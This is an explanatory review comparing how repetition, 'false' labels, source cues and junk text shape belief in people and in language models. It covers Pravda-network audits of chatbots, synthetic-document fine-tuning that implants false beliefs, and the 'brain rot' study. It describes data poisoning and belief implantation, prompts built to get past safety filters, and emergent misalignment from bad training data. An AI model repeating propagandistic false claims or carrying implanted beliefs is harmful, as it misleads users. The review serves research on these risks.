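Only 21 replies (5%) supported a false claim. Thirty-four replies cited a Pravda site, and four of these used it to support a false claim. About two-thirds of the other 30 added a warning or linked the claim to known disinformation, and the rest presented the site as one side of conflicting reports. No reply about a well-known claim cited the Pravda network, as the data-void explanation predicts.

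Several differences in method could partly explain the gap between 5% and 33%. Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts, for choosing obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and for counting some replies that had flagged a claim as disinformation. Their own test included fewer chatbots and took place about seven weeks after NewsGuard's widely reported findings, so AI companies had time to fix the problem. The 416 replies also came from only 13 questions, so the 5% could change considerably with different questions.

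A shortage of reliable sources cannot fully explain the Harvard data either. Copilot made 28 of the 34 citations to Pravda sites, Grok made six, and ChatGPT and Gemini made none. All four chatbots were asked the same questions and had the same web to draw on, so how each one selects its sources must also matter.

The volume and data-void explanations also conflict less than the dispute suggests. If 20 Pravda pages repeat a claim and 2,000 reliable pages cover the same subject, the false pages make up 1% of the total. With only two reliable pages, they make up 91%. Doubling the number of false pages raises these shares only to 2% and 95%. Search engines rank pages instead of picking them at random, so these figures are only a rough guide. But they suggest that extra copies of a claim have little effect and that the supply of reliable pages matters much more. Competing examples seem to play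 a similar role in training.

Millions of articles could still help the network by covering so many obscure claims that some fall into data voids. Alyukov and colleagues doubt that the network targets these gaps, because it republishes pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject. However, it could fill them unintentionally. Lawfare, which covers law and national security, similarly argues that a false story repeated across fringe sites can exploit a data void. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an investigation into chatbots that cite Russian state media, also refers to earlier evidence that hostile states may target data voids deliberately.

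NewsGuard's later work also identifies scarcity as a factor. In June 2025, NewsGuard tested eleven models on false claims from that month's news. The models repeated the claim or failed to answer 40% of the time, which NewsGuard (2025) attributed partly to reliable reporting being scarce or appearing after the false claims. A breaking story is a data void until reporters have checked the facts.

Propaganda could also reach a chatbot through its training data. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports that material from the network is in Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages that AI developers use for training. This does not show that the material survived developers' filters or changed any model's answers. The 2025 audits cannot show whether it did, because the chatbots could search the web while answering. In the Harvard data, 17 of the 21 replies that supported a false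 claim did not rely on a Pravda site, and 14 of the 21 came from Gemini, which never cited one. Those claims could have come from training data, other websites or the model's guesswork. Repeating the questions with web search off would at least show which false claims the models produce without retrieved documents.

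## Human exposure compared with gradient training

Most people who read propaganda can describe what it claims without believing it. A language model trained on harmful text may not respond the same way. The comparison can be tested to some extent, because psychologists and AI researchers have varied similar factors: how often a claim appears, who makes it, and whether it comes with a warning.

The best-known dispute about harmful exposure in people is over whether violent games and films make them more aggressive. Some psychologists think they do, and point to small correlations between exposure and aggression. Critics reply that the measures of aggression are poor and that aggressive people may prefer violent games. Experiments in which people read repeated claims are easier to compare with model training, because the researchers decide what each person reads and how many times.

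### Repetition and belief in people

People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In a typical experiment, participants read statements that few of them could check, then rate the truth of a mixture of old and new ones. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After a correction for small studies that report large effects, repetition raised truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations, a small effect that varied a lot between studies. For news headlines, the increase was only 0.17 standard deviations. *The Trajectory of Truth* (Henderson, Simons and Barr, 2021) found the effect immediately after the first reading and also a day, a week and a month later.

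Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, tested larger numbers of repetitions. Participants saw trivia statements online, such as the length of a giraffe's pregnancy, and rated how interesting they were. A week later they rated how true those statements and some new ones were on a scale from 1 to 6.

| Times seen before | Truth rating, first experiment (51 people) | Truth rating, second experiment (57 people) |
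|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.76 | 3.64 |
| 1 | 4.27 | 4.26 |
| 3 | 4.51 | – |
| 5 | 4.49 | – |
| 7 | 4.49 | – |
| 9 | 4.69 | 4.78 |
| 18 | – | 4.72 |
| 27 | – | 4.87 |

In the second experiment, the first viewing raised the rating by 0.62 and the next 26 together raised it by 0.61. A logarithmic curve fitted the ratings better than a straight line, and the differences beyond nine viewings were not statistically significant. The researchers used only true statements to avoid leaving participants with false beliefs. This probably doesn't matter much, since Ye and colleagues found no significant difference between the effects of repeating true and false statements.

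Prior knowledge only partly protects people from the effect of repetition. Hassan and Barber describe earlier work in which repetition raised belief in statements that contradicted participants' own knowledge, such as "the leopard is the fastest land animal". *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* reports a similar effect on a subject people have firm views about. But according to Ye and colleagues, the effect is unreliable for extremely implausible statements.

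The effect of repetition on belief depends heavily on what people do during the first reading. The effect was 0.47 when participants read passively and 0.42 when they did an unrelated task, but only 0.10 when they had to judge whether each statement was true. General warnings that some statements might be false made no detectable difference. But when participants had some sign that a particular statement was false, they later rated it as less true than a new one (−0.18, not adjusted for other differences between the studies). Corrections after the reading and information about unreliable sources worked well. A plain "false" label had no reliable effect, though this result rests on only five measurements.

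People can therefore reject what they read, but they often don't unless something prompts them to judge it. Repetition can also make them suspicious. In an experiment described by Hassan and Barber, people read an interview that repeated a claim about small loans up to seven times. Repetition made the claim more believable, but it also reduced belief by making readers trust the speaker less and suspect an attempt to persuade them.

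### Training on documents marked as false

If a passage counts towards the loss, a gradient descent step on it makes the model more likely to produce that passage in the same context. There is no separate step for judging whether the text should be learned. The training step does not determine what the model will produce in other contexts. A disclaimer at the top of a document is part of the context, so a model could in principle learn to produce a false claim only after a disclaimer.

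Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested whether models do this. For each of 24 false claims, they fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 AI-written documents that treated the claim as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The claims ranged from plausible news to absurdities such as gravity following an inverse cube law. In one version, every document began with a disclaimer that it was synthetic text meant to make a model believe something false. In another, the disclaimer also listed which parts were false.

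The disclaimers weakened the model's belief in the absurd claims but had little or no effect on its belief in the more plausible ones. The model could understand the disclaimers, since it easily identified the documents as false when the team asked it directly whether they were trustworthy.

Penman (2026), in *Epistemic Goggles*, found much the same in a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. After training on documents that claimed the singer Ed Sheeran had won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics, the model identified the claim as fictional in 22% of its answers, whether or not notices before and after each document had called the story untrue. Across four sets of false claims, the rate with notices ranged from 0% to 22%. Researchers call this negation neglect.

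A likely reason is that the notices do not help the model predict the text. If every document about Sheeran's medal carries one, the rule "say this only after a notice" predicts the documents no better than the simpler rule "say this". The same reasoning may explain why training on bad medical advice makes a model broadly misaligned. Penman also suggests that the few words of the notice have little effect compared with the many words of the document. Mixing in documents that deny the same claims would help distinguish between these explanations.

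Penman's remedy, a tool called Goggles, changes the gradients instead of the text. It is a set of small networks that adjust each update during fine-tuning. Penman trained it to imitate the answers of a model that had been told the documents were fictional. With Goggles, the model identified the false claims as fictional in 76% to 94% of its answers, even though the documents contained no notices. So a model can learn both what a document claims and that the claim is false, but ordinary training did not teach it both. Penman tested Goggles on only one model, using low-rank fine-tuning, and training the tool took about 190 hours of processor time on high-end chips.

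#### Amount and variety of false documents

Slocum and colleagues also varied the number of documents. Belief usually appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens, and the absurd claims needed more. When they held the number of training steps fixed, repeating a smaller set of documents worked about as well for plausible claims as using more distinct documents, but it worked less well for absurd claims. In one case, belief was 80% with 40,000 different documents and 50% with 2,000.

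The team kept the total at 40,000 documents and varied the number of different instructions used to generate them. More variety made little difference when the team asked the model about the claim directly, but it made the model much more likely to use the claim in indirect tasks, such as estimating a bakery's equipment costs after learning a false baking temperature.

In both people and models, belief seems to rise less with each repetition, but the causes are probably different. In a model, the gradient shrinks as the model gets better at predicting the text. In people, the usual explanation is that repetition makes a statement easier to process, and they mistake this ease for a sign of truth. The numbers can't be compared directly, because Hassan and Barber's participants rated trivia they knew little about, while most of the models had to unlearn something.

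People and models are both somewhat less likely to believe implausible claims, and general warnings do little to protect either. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post explaining their technique for instilling false beliefs, then used the technique on it. The model came to believe the false claims just as strongly as it would have without the warning.

### Sources, tags and pretending

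Models sometimes treat text differently according to its source or purpose. Slocum and colleagues showed this with a third version of their test, in which the training examples were conversations instead of documents. A standing instruction told the assistant that a set of claims was false and that it had to pretend they were true. When the team later removed the instruction, the model did not treat the claims as true. The same instruction was less effective at preventing belief when it was placed at the top of ordinary documents.

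The team suggests that the training changed how the model plays a role without changing its normal, truthful behaviour. This resembles inoculation prompting, and also the finding that training on insecure code is harmless when users requested the code for teaching. In all three cases, the context gives the assistant a reason to produce the bad text. A disclaimer on a document only labels the text as bad and doesn't give the model another reason to produce it.

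Models can also learn which sources to trust. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, gave famous people meaningless aliases and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model to answer questions about them. The training data also included definitions linking each alias to a person. Each definition began with one of two random strings, the first marking definitions that agreed with the correct answers and the second marking those that did not.

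In a second stage, the model trained only on new definitions. When it then answered questions, it relied more on the definitions that began with the reliable string. The training loss was almost the same for both kinds of definition, so the model had apparently learned to predict both about equally well. The difference in reliance was small and became noticeable only in models with at least a billion parameters. In one test, the model did even better with definitions that began with a new string, and the team could not explain why.

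This seems to conflict with another result from Slocum and colleagues. They rewrote their documents to cite real experts and institutions, invented ones, or none, and found no difference in how strongly the model believed the claims. Replacing technical language with everyday words weakened belief somewhat on some tests. The results may be consistent if a model learns to use a sign of reliability only when that sign has helped it predict other text. The random strings had helped in this way during the first stage of training, but famous names may be a poor guide to which web pages agree with other pages.

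*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023) describes an earlier method that relies on the same kind of contrast. Developers score the sentences or lines of the training text and put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of each, then prompt the finished model with the "good" marker. The model has still learned to produce the bad text, but in a context that developers can avoid. Because good and bad text carry different markers, the marker helps the model predict what comes next, unlike a notice that appears on every document about a claim. As a side effect, text without markers becomes unfamiliar to the model, but including some unmarked sentences in training probably reduces this. The harm tags of Maini and colleagues apply a similar idea.

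### Reading a claim and training on it

A model that reads a false claim in its input, without being trained on it, behaves more like a sceptical person. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, put false facts in the instructions of Qwen3-8B. When the model went along with a fact, it almost always mentioned that the fact came from its instructions. They also used a method that translates a model's internal activity into words, and found that words such as "false" and "incorrect" were much more prominent than when the instructions contained no fact. After they trained a model on documents that asserted a false fact, this sign of disbelief largely disappeared for that fact but remained for others.

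Slocum and colleagues found a similar difference in behaviour. Instructions could make a model use a false claim in its work, but the model often gave the claim up when another model argued against it, whereas models trained on documents usually defended it. The internal evidence is less consistent. A standard test of whether a model represents a statement as true gave similar results for claims in the instructions and claims learned from documents. Only a stricter test separated the most plausible trained claims from the rest.

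Training can change how a model responds to what it reads, so the difference between reading and training isn't fixed. Sutradhar and Roger fine-tuned a model on documents about many different false facts, each preceded by a tag containing the fact. They then put new facts in the tag and measured how often the model acted on them without mentioning where they came from. On simple questions, the rate was 9% in the original model, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. When challenged, the model still held these beliefs less firmly than a model trained on documents about the particular fact. Training a model to trust everything in a certain part of its input could therefore remove much of the scepticism that protects it from false documents there.

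### The Rescorla–Wagner rule

Some animal learning does resemble gradient descent. In 1972, the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a rule for how animals learn that a cue, such as a tone, predicts an outcome, such as food. Each cue has an associative strength V, and after each trial the strength of every cue that was present changes by

ΔV = α × (λ − total V).

Here λ is 1 if food arrives and 0 if it doesn't, and total V is the sum of the strengths of all the cues present. The number α is larger for more noticeable cues. The term in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between what happened and what the animal expected.

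Suppose a tone with α = 0.4 and a faint light with α = 0.1 always appear together before food. After many trials, the error reaches zero with the tone at 0.8 and the light at 0.2, and further pairings change nothing. The lower rows of the table show what happens when the experimenter then presents the tone alone, without food.

| Trial | Cues | Food | Error | Tone after | Light after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
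| 1 | Tone and light | Yes | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 2 | Tone and light | Yes | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| After many pairings | Tone and light | Yes | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Next | Tone | No | −0.80 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| Next | Tone and light | Yes | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.23 |
| Next | Tone | No | −0.61 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Next | Tone and light | Yes | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.27 |

The trials without food weaken the tone's association with food, which leaves an error for the light to reduce on the next pairing. If the two kinds of trial keep alternating, the tone's strength falls towards 0 and the light's rises towards 1. *Homeopathic Learning* points out that clean examples play a similar role in its experiments. In the German experiment, the number-list task corresponds to the tone, the name Michael to the light and the German answers to the food, so the clean lists act like the trials with the tone alone.

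The Rescorla–Wagner rule is a form of gradient descent. If the loss is half the squared error, ½(λ − total V)², its gradient for each cue present is −(λ − total V), and a step in the opposite direction gives the rule's update. A language model's update has the same form, with 1 − P as the prediction error for the correct token.

The similarity does not extend easily to people reading false claims. An animal in a conditioning experiment finds out whether food arrives, but a person who reads that the leopard is the fastest animal gets no such feedback. The person still tends to find the claim more believable the next time. A model in training does get feedback, but it comes from the text itself. The next word counts as correct because it is there, so training teaches the model to predict a document's claims even when they are false.

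### Popular posts and "brain rot"

"Brain rot" is a popular term for the mental decline that people blame on too much trivial online content. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested whether something similar happens to language models. They continued pretraining four models on posts from Twitter (now X), then gave each a short round of instruction tuning.

The team defined junk in two ways. The first definition covered short, popular posts, with fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, reposts and replies. The comparison posts had more than 100 tokens and no such reactions. The second definition covered posts that an AI model judged sensational or superficial. The model agreed with human raters 76% of the time. The team varied the share of junk while keeping the total amount of text about the same, so the number of junk posts and the exposure to them rose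 with the share.

The table gives results for Llama 3 8B. Reasoning is the percentage of harder school science questions the model answered correctly when asked to think step by step. Risk is a score from 0 to 100 for how readily it followed harmful requests. Before it was trained on any posts, the model scored 77.2 for reasoning and 61.4 for risk.

| Junk share | Reasoning, popular short posts | Reasoning, sensational posts | Risk, popular short posts | Risk, sensational posts |
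|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72.1 | 76.6 | 68.0 | 83.8 |
| 20% | 71.2 | 77.6 | 68.6 | 85.4 |
| 50% | 69.3 | 77.3 | 89.0 | 89.6 |
| 80% | 64.1 | 77.6 | 90.6 | 89.8 |
| 100% | 57.2 | 67.7 | 88.8 | 84.4 |

Reasoning declined steadily as the share of popular short posts rose. Sensational posts lowered it only when they made up all the data, so replacing a fifth of them with better posts prevented the damage. The safety results are harder to attribute to these junk posts, because even the comparison posts raised the risk score, in one case by more than 22 points. Scores on a personality test were also erratic. The psychopathy score was 39.7 with no popular short posts, 29.4 with 50% and 75.7 with 100%.

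Much of the decline in reasoning occurred because the model trained on short posts and learned to write short answers. Its most common failure was answering without reasoning first, which happened in 84% of the wrong answers after training on popular short posts. This also happened in more than 70% of the wrong answers from every other version of the model, so it was not a new kind of failure.

Length explains only part of the effect, because popularity had an effect of its own. When Xing and colleagues selected posts only by popularity, reasoning scores were 16.6 points lower with junk than with comparison posts. When they selected only by length, the difference was 10.0 points. Length mattered more for harmful requests, where junk selected by length raised the risk score by 28.6 points and junk selected by popularity raised it by 6.4. The study doesn't establish why popular posts damage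 reasoning more than unpopular ones.

The damage was hard to reverse. After further training on 50,000 instruction examples, which contained 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk, the junk-trained model still scored 17.3 points below the original model on reasoning. Some of that gap may not be due to junk, since the model trained only on comparison posts also scored 5 points below the original. Asking the junk-trained model to criticise and correct its own answers raised its error rate, while criticism from a stronger model helped considerably.

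The human analogy helped Xing and colleagues choose what to test. They looked at popularity, which a filter for text quality would have missed, because of concerns about what holds people's attention online. But the analogy doesn't explain the results. A model doesn't get distracted or choose to keep scrolling, and learning to imitate short, unreasoned text accounts for part of the decline. The research on people that they cite also mostly reports associations between heavy use and problems such as distress, which cannot show that the posts caused those problems.

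None of these studies gave people and models the same material and the same test, so none directly compares how they respond to repeated claims, "false" labels, unreliable sources or junk posts. Repeated claims would be the easiest place to start, because researchers could invent statements new to both people and models, vary the number of repetitions and the labels, then have people rate them a week later and models rate them after training.
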